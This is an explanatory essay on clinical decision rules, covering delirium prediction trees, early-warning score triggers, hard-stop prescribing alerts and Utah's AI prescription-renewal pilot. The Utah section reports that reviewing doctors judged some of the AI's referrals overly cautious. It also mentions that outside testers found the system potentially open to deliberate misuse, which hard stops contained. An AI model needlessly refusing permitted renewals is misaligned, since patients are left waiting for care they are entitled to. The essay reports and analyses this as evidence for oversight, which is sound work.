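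The comparison was also with the department's earlier practice, which scores can improve on too. McNutt and Selker (1988), in *How Did the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, report that the logistic instrument cut coronary care admissions of patients without ischaemia by 30%.

### Trees for delirium after surgery

Delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and thinking, is common in older patients after an operation. Guidelines recommend screening every surgical patient at least twice a day for five days, but few hospitals follow this well. A quick way to identify high-risk patients would therefore be useful.

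*Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees* (Heinrich, Woike and colleagues, 2022) presents two trees built from research data on 394 patients aged 65 or over in Berlin, of whom 99 developed delirium. The first, for use before surgery, takes up to four questions, about other illnesses, the site of the operation, general physical status and frailty. The second, for use after surgery, uses the length of the anaesthesia, age and other illnesses. On the patients used to build them, the first tree had a balanced accuracy of 65% and the second 76%.

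To estimate performance on new patients, the researchers repeatedly built models on a random half of the data and tested them on the other half. With information from before surgery, logistic regression beat the simpler tree-building method in 76% of the splits. When information from the operation was added, the two tree-building methods averaged about 70% balanced accuracy and beat regression in 56% and 62% of the splits. Heinrich and colleagues reasonably conclude that the trees performed similarly to regression, but not necessarily better.

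Wegwarth, Balzer and colleagues (2026), in *Translating predictive models into clinical practice*, then applied both trees to the routine records of 61,150 surgical patients at the Charité hospitals in Berlin. The first tree's balanced accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing, and the second's fell to 53%. Choosing new cut-offs for the same questions raised these figures to 54% and 59%.

This was a hard test for any model. The new patients had an average age of 53, and 9% had delirium, compared with 25% in the research data. Delirium was also defined differently. In the routine data, one point on a nursing scale in the recovery room was enough, whereas the earlier study required two points or other evidence and followed patients for up to a week. The records also lacked two of the trees' main variables, the illness score and the site of surgery, so the researchers had to reconstruct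 them from diagnosis and billing codes.

Published regression models also performed poorly on these records. Giesa, Haufe and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting postoperative delirium assessed by the Nursing Screening Delirium Scale*, used data from the same hospitals to retrain two models designed for intensive care. The models reached an AUC of about 0.61 with information from before surgery, compared with 0.75 to 0.89 in their original tests.

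### The cut-off behind the comparison

Wegwarth and colleagues also built new trees on the routine data and compared them with other methods. These are the results on test patients, using information from before surgery.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-and-frugal tree, better of two methods | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Logistic regression | 3% | 99.7% | 51% |
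| Random forest | 4% | 99.8% | 52% |
| Support vector machine | 3% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Unrestricted decision tree | 0% | 99.6% | 50% |

The sensitivities suggest that the trees' large apparent advantage comes from how the cut-offs were set. The rival methods classified almost no patients as positive, which is what happens when a program uses its default cut-off of 50% and only 9% of patients have delirium. Very few patients then have a predicted risk above 50%, even if the model ranks them well. This explanation fits the share of flagged patients who had delirium, which was 50% for the regression and 65% for the random forest. The researchers had set the trees, by contrast, to maximise balanced accuracy.

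This choice matters because, when 9% of patients have delirium, balanced accuracy counts a missed case as about ten times as bad as a false alarm (91/9). A 50% cut-off makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. So the study compared trees tuned for a ten-to-one ratio with models apparently set for one to one, then scored them all at ten to one. Heinrich and colleagues had avoided this problem in the 2022 study by setting the regression's cut-off to the share of delirious patients in the training data, and the two methods roughly tied.

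The results from Giesa and colleagues provide a check, because they chose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, and therefore the highest balanced accuracy. Their logistic regression, which used information from before surgery, had an AUC of 0.70 and a balanced accuracy of about 65%. With information from the operation added, their neural network had an AUC of 0.78 and a balanced accuracy of about 71%. The next table applies the published sensitivities and specificities to 1,000 patients, 90 of them with delirium.

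| | Cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before surgery, new tree | 50 | 319 |
| Before surgery, regression with apparent default cut-off | 3 | 3 |
| Before surgery, Giesa's regression with tuned cut-off | 55 | 294 |
| With data from the operation, new tree | 56 | 373 |
| With data from the operation, Giesa's neural network | 68 | 317 |

With a suitable cut-off, regression catches 55 cases instead of 3 and does slightly better than the tree on both kinds of error. The neural network's lead over the tree is larger. These comparisons are also slightly unfair to the trees, because Giesa and colleagues had many more variables, counted operations instead of patients, and appear to have chosen their cut-offs on the test data, which makes the results look a little better than they would be in use. Part of the gap may come from the extra information. A fair test would give both methods the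 same variables and tune both cut-offs on the training data.

Wegwarth and colleagues do not claim that trees are better in general, and they acknowledge that the low rate of delirium may have affected the results. Their more modest conclusion, that trees perform comparably to complex models on such records, isn't well supported either, because the complex models were not tested fairly.

The tree the researchers propose for use before surgery is also less sensitive than the ones in the comparison. It uses age, physical status and whether the operation is on the bones, joints or muscles, and needs an average of only 1.5 questions per patient. It detects just 32% of delirium cases, with a specificity of 85%. The researchers preferred trees with fewer questions when accuracy was similar, but a hospital that wants to prevent delirium might well choose a more sensitive one.

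A model can use few variables without being a single decision tree. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postoperative delirium in non-cardiac surgery* describes a boosted-tree model, which adds up the results of many small trees. The model was built from the records of 203,374 patients at a Korean hospital and uses only five variables, including age and the length of the operation. Of these patients, 1.4% had a diagnosis of delirium. The best cut-off was a probability of 2%, which gave a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84%. A 50% cut-off would probably have missed nearly every case.

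### One extreme vital sign

Early-warning scores combine a sum with a non-compensatory rule. In the British system, NEWS, nurses record seven items, such as breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness, and give each up to 3 points according to how abnormal it is. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent response at a total of 5 or more and an emergency response at 7. It also calls for an urgent ward-based response if any one item scores 3. A patient with an extreme breathing rate and no other abnormal items scores only 3 in total, so the sum alone would not trigger that response.

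The committee that designed the score added the single-sign trigger by consensus. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, tested the trigger on 942,887 sets of vital signs from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth. They looked for death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. Patients with a total of 3 from a single sign had about a quarter of the odds of such an event compared with patients with a total of 5, yet under the guidance a doctor would be called to both.

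| | Total of 5 or more | Total of 5 or more, or any single 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a doctor per day | 220 | 307 |
| Serious events detected per day | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Share of serious events detected | 93.6% | 96.3% |

The single-sign trigger adds 87 calls a day and detects about one more event every 11 days. That is nearly 1,000 extra calls for each extra event, compared with about 74 calls per event when the total score is the only trigger.

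Lowering the required total might catch as many extra events as the trigger does, with fewer extra alerts. When Jarvis and colleagues counted one randomly chosen set of signs per hospital stay, the trigger raised detection from 70.5% to 75.2% and the number of alerts by 51%. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, which used data from another English hospital, found that lowering the total multiplied alerts by about 1.8 for every 10 points of sensitivity gained. At that rate, a gain of 4.7 points would increase alerts by about a third. This comparison is rough because the hospitals used different versions of the score and the total can only change in whole points.

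The Portsmouth data may underestimate the risk from a single extreme sign. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and one very abnormal sign is easier to notice and treat than several mild ones, so some patients may have avoided a serious event because someone acted. Jarvis and colleagues accept that a truly extreme value should always bring help, but they argue that a score of 3 is usually not extreme enough. They suggest setting separate limits at which the risk matches that of a total of 5, which would keep the non-compensatory rule but base its cut-offs on data.

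Newer studies also find that single-sign systems produce many alerts. *Using workload capacity indicators* compared warning systems across 683,617 admissions, including Between the Flags, an Australian system that responds to individual signs. NEWS2, the current version of the British score, was much better than Between the Flags at separating patients who died or needed intensive care from the rest. It produced 1.9 to 5.5 alerts per 100 patient-days, depending on the alert level, compared with 4.1 to 18 for Between the Flags.

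More frequent measurement gives early warning of more complications but also produces more false alarms. In *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of surgical wards, sensor alarms triggered by single vital signs gave early warning of 13 of 15 complications. They also went off twice per patient per day, and 84% were false. A score of 5 or more from the nurses' manual measurements gave early warning of only 27% of complications, with one alarm per patient every ten days. The sensors measured continuously and the nurses did not, so the choice of rule explains only part of this difference.

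Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, argue for acting on a single warning sign. Their American hospital calls an intensive-care team to the bedside when a patient shows any one of 14 signs. Of 182 calls, only 10 (5.5%) involved a patient who would have reached 7 points on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), yet 122 ended with a transfer to a higher level of care.

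This comparison has several problems. It includes only patients for whom staff had already called the team, so it can't show how many deteriorating patients either system missed. Nearly half of the warning signs in these calls, including staff concern about the patient's condition, had no equivalent in NEWS, so the advantage may come from better information rather than the rule. The scoring method also seems to have put NEWS at a disadvantage. The researchers assigned points to the signs that had prompted the call. If they gave none for milder abnormalities, a patient with one warning sign could score at most 5 points, below the threshold of 7. The hospital had few cardiac arrests, at 0.8 per 1,000 admissions, but its intensive-care team's quick response may explain that just as well as the trigger does.

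### When a short rule should match a full model

A short rule gives the same advice as a full model when one finding outweighs all the others together. Suppose a patient with none of three findings has odds of disease of 1 to 20, and treatment is worthwhile once the odds reach 1 to 2. The findings are independent and multiply the odds by 20, 3 and 2. The first finding alone raises the odds to 1 to 1, so a patient who has it should be treated whether or not the others are present. The other two together raise the odds only to 6 to 20, which is below the treatment threshold, so checking the first finding is enough to decide treatment for every patient.

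Now suppose the findings multiply the odds by 5, 4 and 4. Any one of them alone leaves the odds at 5 to 20 or lower, and any two raise them to at least 16 to 20. The right rule is to treat patients with two or more findings, so the first finding is never enough to decide. A fast-and-frugal tree has to decide immediately for one of the two possible answers to its first question, so it will get some patients wrong.

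Early-warning scores resemble the second case. Jarvis and colleagues found that the risk roughly doubled with each extra point between totals of 3 and 5. Several mild abnormalities can therefore be as dangerous as one severe one, and a rule that looks for a single extreme sign will miss them. Using fewer grades for each sign seems to do less harm than not adding the signs together. *Can binary early warning scores perform as well* (2015) tested a version of NEWS that scores each sign only as normal or abnormal and adds up the results. Only the full NEWS performed better than this simpler version, but the simpler version could create considerably more work for staff.

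Raab and Gigerenzer list three conditions that favour short rules: findings that differ greatly in how well they predict, findings that overlap, and scarce information. Overlap helps because a second finding that usually accompanies the first adds little, so a short rule can do well even with plenty of data. Viana, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of avoidable patients at triage in a Paediatric Emergency Department*, used 507,708 visits to predict which children would need only a consultation. A small tree based on the main complaint and the triage level did only slightly worse than methods such as neural networks. The tree drew on several findings through the triage level, which summarises a nurse's assessment of the child's appearance, breathing, heart rate and circulation. These models also used a 50% cut-off, but it was much less of a problem because 41.6% of the visits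 were avoidable.

One argument for short rules is that flexible models learn accidental patterns when data are scarce. In the 2022 delirium study, each training set had 197 patients, about 50 of them with delirium. When information from the operation was included, an unrestricted decision tree had a balanced accuracy of 84% on the training patients but only 66% on new ones, compared with about 70% on new patients for the short trees. Heinrich and colleagues acknowledge that the case for complex methods gets stronger as data accumulate. The later study had about 5,500 cases of delirium, so overfitting is a much weaker reason to prefer a short tree there.

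Short rules also save effort when each answer takes time, money or a painful test. That advantage mostly disappears if a computer can read the answers from the patient's record. *Machine learning-based delirium prediction in surgical in-patients* tested a model that did this for 738 surgical patients, with no extra work for staff. The model identified 82.5% of the patients who developed delirium and correctly ruled it out in 72.9% of the rest.

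A short rule helps people who apply it without a computer, even if it is no more accurate than a longer one. Keller and colleagues taught people to classify vehicles approaching a military checkpoint using a fast-and-frugal tree, a complete tree or a risk table, all of which gave the same answers. Participants learned the fast-and-frugal tree more quickly, made fewer mistakes with it under time pressure and remembered it better in a surprise test. The experiment was not medical, but the same advantages would plausibly help at an accident scene or on a busy ward.

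A short tree is less suitable when the trade-off between errors varies. A three-question tree sorts patients into four groups, so it can give at most four risk estimates. A hospital whose monitored beds fill up can raise a regression's cut-off from 9% to 12% without changing the model. With a tree, it may have to change the questions or where they stop, and staff would then have to learn a new rule.

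## How do clinical systems now in use apply hard limits, and at what cost?

Hospital prescribing software has long applied hard limits through alerts that appear when a doctor enters an order. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, distinguish two kinds. A soft stop shows a warning that the doctor usually only has to acknowledge to continue. A hard stop blocks the order unless the doctor takes a significant step, such as calling a pharmacist, and some hard stops can't be overridden at all. The doctor can still decide after a soft stop that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but a hard stop leaves room for that judgment only as part of the extra step.

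### A trial that ended early

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept doing it. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe their team's randomised trial of a nearly hard-stop alert, which began in August 2006 at two of the university's hospitals. The team assigned 985 clinicians, mostly doctors in training, to the alert and 986 to the usual phone calls.

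The alert appeared 194 times, for orders involving 52 patients. In the control group, 148 orders involving 44 patients would have triggered it. The team counted an order as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. The success rate was 57% for the alerts and 13.5% for the control orders. The alert worked best in the first three months, and its effect then declined steadily.

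The 10-minute limit favoured the alert, which appeared at once. A pharmacist's call might have come after the limit, so the control figure may miss some orders that clinicians later cancelled. The measure also counts every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug.

Four patients in the alert group missed treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether a control group was ethical.

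The exception route was incomplete. A clinician who urgently needed the antibiotic could call the pharmacy or enter prevention of Pneumocystis pneumonia (a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems) as the reason. Clinicians entered that reason only seven times. When a clinician ordered warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic, the only instruction in the message was to stop the antibiotic. Calling the pharmacist could still have got the warfarin through, but the message mentioned that option only for antibiotic orders. Two of the four delays involved warfarin, which is consistent with this gap, but four cases are too few to show that the wording caused the delays.

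Strom and Schinnar conclude that it is unclear whether the benefits of the alert outweighed its harms. To find out, someone would have to check how many patients who received both drugs the combination harmed.

### When is it worth blocking an order?

Clinicians dismiss most ordinary warnings. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by van der Sijs and colleagues that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many alerts have little clinical relevance and clinicians are right to dismiss them, so a high override rate is not necessarily a failure. But clinicians may get used to dismissing alerts and miss the few that matter.

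Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, and 58 reported better prescribing. These included 89% of the non-randomised studies but only 62% of the 13 randomised trials, so weaker designs may have exaggerated the benefit. Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement. The warfarin trial is among the 58 because it changed what clinicians prescribed.

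Allergy alerts improved prescribing in all four studies that isolated their effect, while drug-interaction alerts did so in only five of ten. None of the allergy studies was randomised, but the difference is plausible because a serious allergy almost always rules a drug out, whereas doctors can often manage an interaction by changing the dose or monitoring the patient. Interaction alerts can still work well if they suit the setting. In a Dutch randomised trial of alerts tailored to intensive care, patients received fewer high-risk drug combinations and had shorter stays in the unit.

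The treatment threshold H / (H + B) also applies to hard stops, with B as the benefit of stopping a mistake and H as the harm of blocking an order the patient needs. A hard stop does more good than harm on average if the share of blocked orders that are mistakes exceeds this threshold. If blocking a needed order is a third as bad as letting a mistake through (H = 1 and B = 3), more than 25% of the blocked orders must be mistakes. If a pharmacist can release a needed order within minutes, H might fall to 0.1, which lowers the required share to about 3%. A hard stop with a fast exception route can therefore be worthwhile even if most of the orders it blocks are needed, as long as the pharmacist doesn't release the mistakes too.

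In HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, an article on computerised physician order entry, Strom argues for using hard stops very sparingly, where there is no alternative. His example is an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Nearly every such order is a mistake, and delaying acne treatment does little harm, so a hard stop easily meets his standard. Prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic is a harder case, because some patients urgently need both.

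### Fixed rules in Utah's prescription pilot

An AI system in Utah renews prescriptions under similar hard limits. The company Doctronic launched it in January 2026 under a state programme that suspends some licensing rules so that companies can test AI products. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more.

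The AI may renew only the 192 drugs on a fixed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new prescription, change an existing treatment or renew a controlled substance. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Patients must prove their identity and photograph the prescription label or pill bottle. The system then checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic record of what pharmacies have dispensed.

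Within those limits, the model decides whether to renew by applying clinical guidelines to the patient's answers. Its questions cover what the drug is for, how well it is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It must refer the case to a doctor if the information conflicts, if the patient may have a complication, or if the case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement does not define those thresholds, so an outsider can't tell whether one worrying answer is always enough to stop a renewal or whether reassuring answers can offset it.

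The drug list is easier to verify and enforce. If a separate program checks each renewal against the list, nothing a patient types can add a drug to it. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

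The exclusion of drugs that require laboratory monitoring depends on a judgment about how much monitoring is too much, and other experts might judge differently. Metformin, five statins and the thyroid drug levothyroxine are all on the list, although according to the memorandum, kidney tests are relevant to metformin, liver tests are relevant to statins, and thyroid tests are among the useful results in a medical record.

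### Facts that never reach the rule

A radiotherapy wish-list can check its limits against a calculated dose, but a prescribing rule can only check what the patient reports or the record contains. According to the memorandum, the pharmacy record in the Utah pilot does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or reactions to a single dose. The system will detect a newer prescription at a different dose and refer the patient to a doctor. But if a doctor has told the patient to stop a drug, the old prescription can still look active.

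Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the list, can harm a fetus. A rule against renewing it in pregnancy would work only if the patient knew she was pregnant and said so. Similarly, a patient on the anticoagulant apixaban might start taking ibuprofen bought at a supermarket, which raises the risk of bleeding but would not appear in a prescription record.

The state considered a hard requirement to fill these gaps. Under it, the AI could renew a prescription only after retrieving the patient's medical record from another provider, or after the patient agreed to a free video or phone appointment with a clinician. The policy office instead recommended a softer rule, under which Doctronic must encourage patients to do one or the other and record the reason if they decline. The office argued that a hard requirement would shut out many of the estimated 22% of Utah adults who have no regular doctor.

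That figure overstates the loss of access. People without a regular doctor could still have chosen the free appointment, so only those who refused it or could not attend would have lost access. The office also argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. This argument is reasonable for vitamin D but much weaker for anticoagulants.

The office did propose stricter rules for some of the riskier drugs:

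- Remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and by the same reasoning other drugs of its class.
- Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, ask about signs of bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and invasive procedures. Any "yes" sends the request to a doctor. Patients also need current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a doctor.
- Never renew a short course of steroids automatically, and require regular visits to a doctor for long-term prednisone.
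- For the diuretic chlorthalidone, require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit to a doctor at day 90.

The bleeding questions form a disjunctive rule, so reassuring information can't offset a report of blood in the urine. The laboratory requirements also partly undo the more lenient policy on records, because a patient who declines to share a medical record may have no results on file, and then the AI can't renew the drug.

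These rules apply to named drugs, so they can miss others with similar risks. The bleeding proposal omits ticagrelor, which is on the list and, like clopidogrel, stops platelets from clumping. The chlorthalidone proposal omits hydrochlorothiazide, a closely related diuretic that is also on the list. Rules for whole drug classes would be safer, and the office already reasons by class about flecainide.

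The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists one drug that the state removed, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

### What the early results measure

The agreement reduces human review in three steps. Doctors check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. From then on, they check a monthly sample of 5–10%. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes their argument that renewals require "reassessment and clinical decision-making". In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026),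 state officials refused because doctors were still approving every renewal.

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The table converts the published percentages to counts per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Reviewing doctor's view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
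| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Refer to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Considered it overly cautious | 87 |

Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that either a first or a second doctor considered 97% appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some of them.

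The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. A more basic problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention new kidney disease, the AI and the doctor would agree because neither knew about it. High agreement is evidence that the model handles the available facts much as doctors do, but not that it has all the important facts.

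Patient outcomes would be a better test. In an update at about three months, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and that the reported disagreements between the AI and doctors carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The early safety results are reassuring, but serious harm from a wrong renewal should be rare, so a small pilot could easily miss it.

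The 87 overly cautious referrals do little harm while a doctor reviews every case anyway. They will matter more in the later phases, when referred patients will wait longer than others. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The policy office welcomes caution for now and says it is in no hurry to reduce it. The office must approve in writing any drug added to the list. Loosening the referral thresholds could expose patients to as much risk as adding a drug, but who must approve such a change is less clear because the thresholds aren't in the agreement.

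### Where patients go when the AI stops

Patients in the Doctronic pilot can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any AI renewal to one. But if the first checks fail because the system can't read the label or match the name on it to the patient's identity, the patient gets only an apology and an email address for technical support. Someone who recently married and changed her name could therefore run out of a heart drug because of a name mismatch unrelated to her health.

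A patient whose drug is not on the list has to find another prescriber, and new patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment. State law partly addresses this by letting a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, if the patient is already using the drug and it is not a controlled drug. This makes it safer to remove a drug like flecainide from the list, because a patient who needs it has some time to find a doctor.

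### Limiting the choice instead of the patient

Utah approved two more prescribing pilots in October 2026, too recently to have produced meaningful results. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a prescription renewal service from August AI, similar to Doctronic's, and an acne service from Nolla Health that writes new prescriptions. HealthDay describes Nolla's limits in more detail.

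| | Doctronic | August AI | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | Renew a listed drug | Renew a non-controlled long-term drug for a stable adult | Prescribe one of eight acne creams or gels |
| Forbidden | New prescriptions, changes to treatment | New prescriptions, dose changes | Pills |
| Left to the AI | Whether renewal is appropriate | Whether the request passes checks for interactions, gaps in treatment and suicide risk | How severe the acne is and which treatment to use |
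| First stage of review | Doctor approves each renewal | Licensed prescriber approves each refill | Doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients |

Nolla's model has the most freedom. It scores the acne from a scan of the patient's face, combines the score with the medical history and chooses a treatment. Its mistakes should still usually do less harm than Doctronic's, because the most likely side effects of the permitted drugs are redness, dryness and peeling. The ban on pills also rules out oral isotretinoin, so the system can't prescribe it to a pregnant patient, even if it has no record of the pregnancy.

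A ban on a drug works even if all the system's information about the patient is wrong, whereas a rule that permits the drug except in certain patients fails whenever the system doesn't identify one of them. Developers can therefore ban drugs outright if they are dangerous to prescribe on wrong information and patients can get them elsewhere without harmful delay. Apixaban meets the first condition but perhaps not the second, since a patient who runs out may have a stroke while waiting for an appointment. For such a drug, automatic renewal with questions about bleeding and quick referral to a doctor could be safer than a ban, provided a doctor is available.

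## What are the strongest objections to strict priority?

Any rule that allows no trade-offs can cause harm as well as prevent it. A ban on automatic renewals of apixaban, for example, might do both. Critics argue that strict priority gives absurd results when risks differ only slightly, and that rigid categories sacrifice benefits. They also ask who has the right to rank the priorities, and whether a cautious form of expected utility would work better.

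### Tiny differences in risk

Suppose drug A seriously harms 1.0000% of patients and cures 40%, while drug B seriously harms 1.0001% and cures 90%. A rule that puts avoiding serious harm first picks drug A. If a million patients take A instead of B, one fewer suffers serious harm and 500,000 fewer are cured.

Philosophers have debated whether moral theories can rank some considerations strictly above others when outcomes are uncertain. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that such theories then risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends strict priorities against three versions of this objection, called the permissiveness, risk and agglomeration problems.

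The permissiveness problem arises if we treat the worst harm as infinitely bad. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a fatal disease that any of three drugs would cure. The drugs cause a fatal reaction with probabilities of 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million. An infinite loss remains infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero, so all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity. The rule therefore permits the doctor to choose any of them, which is clearly wrong.

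Lexicographic expected value, which is expected utility without the continuity axiom, solves this by giving each outcome a list of finite values, one for each priority. If preventing death comes first and preventing headaches second, a death has the value (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). The three drugs have average values of (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the doctor should choose the third.

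It doesn't help with drugs A and B, because A's first entry is −0.010000 and B's is −0.010001, so A still ranks higher. Smith illustrates this risk problem with a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend. The drive has a tiny chance of a fatal crash, so under a strict priority for life we should stay at home, however many headaches the painkillers would relieve.

Lee-Stronach replies that we can ignore outcomes whose probability is below a threshold, which can vary with the stakes and the time available. This makes the drive acceptable but still rules out drug B, because a 1% risk of serious harm is too large to ignore, even though the difference in risk between the drugs is tiny. To ignore that difference, the rule needs either a tolerance, which can lead to circular choices, or a fixed limit on risk, which avoids them. If the limit is 2%, both drugs are acceptable and the doctor can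 choose B.

Thresholds lead to the agglomeration problem, in which risks that are each small enough to ignore add up to one that isn't. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 5 million, and someone takes a random pill from a pile of 10 million, of which 10 are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. If we count being poisoned as one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million and we have to consider it. If we count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million and we can ignore them all. Smith points out that if we also count each painkiller separately, every outcome falls below the threshold and the expected value is undefined. Similarly, whether a clinical system considers fatal liver failure could depend on whether its database has one entry for it or a separate entry for each cause.

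Lee-Stronach would compare each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome, so that at least one outcome always remains. Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change the answer. He proposes ignoring an outcome only if it would be abnormal, meaning that it would call for a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a working car would need such an explanation, but picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some would not, even if each pill is counted separately.

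This solution would be hard to use in medicine because clinical models estimate how often something happens, not how much explanation it would need. Known side effects also seem more like the poisoned pills than the crash, because a death from a drug known to kill one patient in a million needs no special explanation. If so, the system could ignore very few known side effects, and the risk problem would return.

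A hospital can avoid most of these difficulties by limiting the total probability of all serious harms, which stays the same however the database divides them. The limit should also cover the whole course of treatment. If a drug carries a 0.05% risk of serious harm each month, every monthly renewal falls under a limit of 0.1%, but the risk over five years is about 3%.

Giving strict priority to avoiding serious harm requires someone to define serious harm. The precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty doesn't excuse failing to prevent a grave threat, has the same problem. One way to make it precise is to minimise the probability of catastrophe first and consider ordinary costs and benefits only when options tie. Suppose a health agency defines a catastrophe as 1,000 patients needing intensive care. Under this rule, it may accept a risk of 999 such patients in return for a large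 enough benefit, but no benefit can justify even a slightly higher probability of 1,000. One extra patient can't matter enough to justify that difference. Death is a clearer dividing line, but many serious harms, such as kidney damage, come in degrees.

A defender can reply that strict priority is only an approximation, useful when nobody can estimate the probabilities and values well enough to calculate with. This is reasonable when choosing between a drug that often damages the liver and one that hardly ever does. It doesn't justify choosing drug A over drug B, because there the rule relies on an estimate accurate to one patient in a million. The objection therefore seems decisive against strict priority for a risk that comes in degrees, but much weaker against a limit on total risk, provided the system still weighs any risk below the limit against the benefits.

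### Lungs and hard boundaries

Priority rules for allocating scarce treatments can waste benefit on a large scale. In March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donor organs in the United States, stopped using one such rule to allocate lungs.

*Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) describes both the old and new systems for allocating donor lungs. The old system sorted candidates into ordered groups, such as those with the same blood type as the donor at hospitals within 250 nautical miles. It then ranked the candidates in each group by a score that combined urgency with expected survival after a transplant. This rule was lexicographic because the score mattered only between candidates in the same group.

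Suppose two lung transplant candidates have the donor's blood type and differ only in urgency and distance. Without a transplant, the healthier candidate would live for an estimated 330 days of the next year and the sicker one for 100. The healthier candidate's hospital is 240 nautical miles from the donor, and the sicker candidate's is 260. The old system would have offered the lungs to the healthier candidate first because that hospital is 20 nautical miles closer.

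OPTN's official reason for moving to continuous distribution of lungs was that hard boundaries prevent a patient on the lower-priority side from ranking ahead of anyone on the other side (*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Concept Paper*). OPTN's ethics paper (2021) adds that a system without these boundaries should be more equitable, flexible and transparent.

The new system gives each candidate a composite score out of 100. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the maximum points for each part, along with a revision that took effect in May 2026.

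| | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, height and immune sensitivity, which can make donors hard to find | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 or having donated an organ | 25 | 23.61 |
| Distance from the donor | 10 | 15 |

If d is the number of days a candidate would be expected to live in the next year without a transplant, the original score gives

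Urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

The candidate with 330 days gets 0.4 points and the one with 100 days gets 9.7. The extra 20 miles lower the sicker candidate's score by only about 0.03 points, so that candidate now ranks first.

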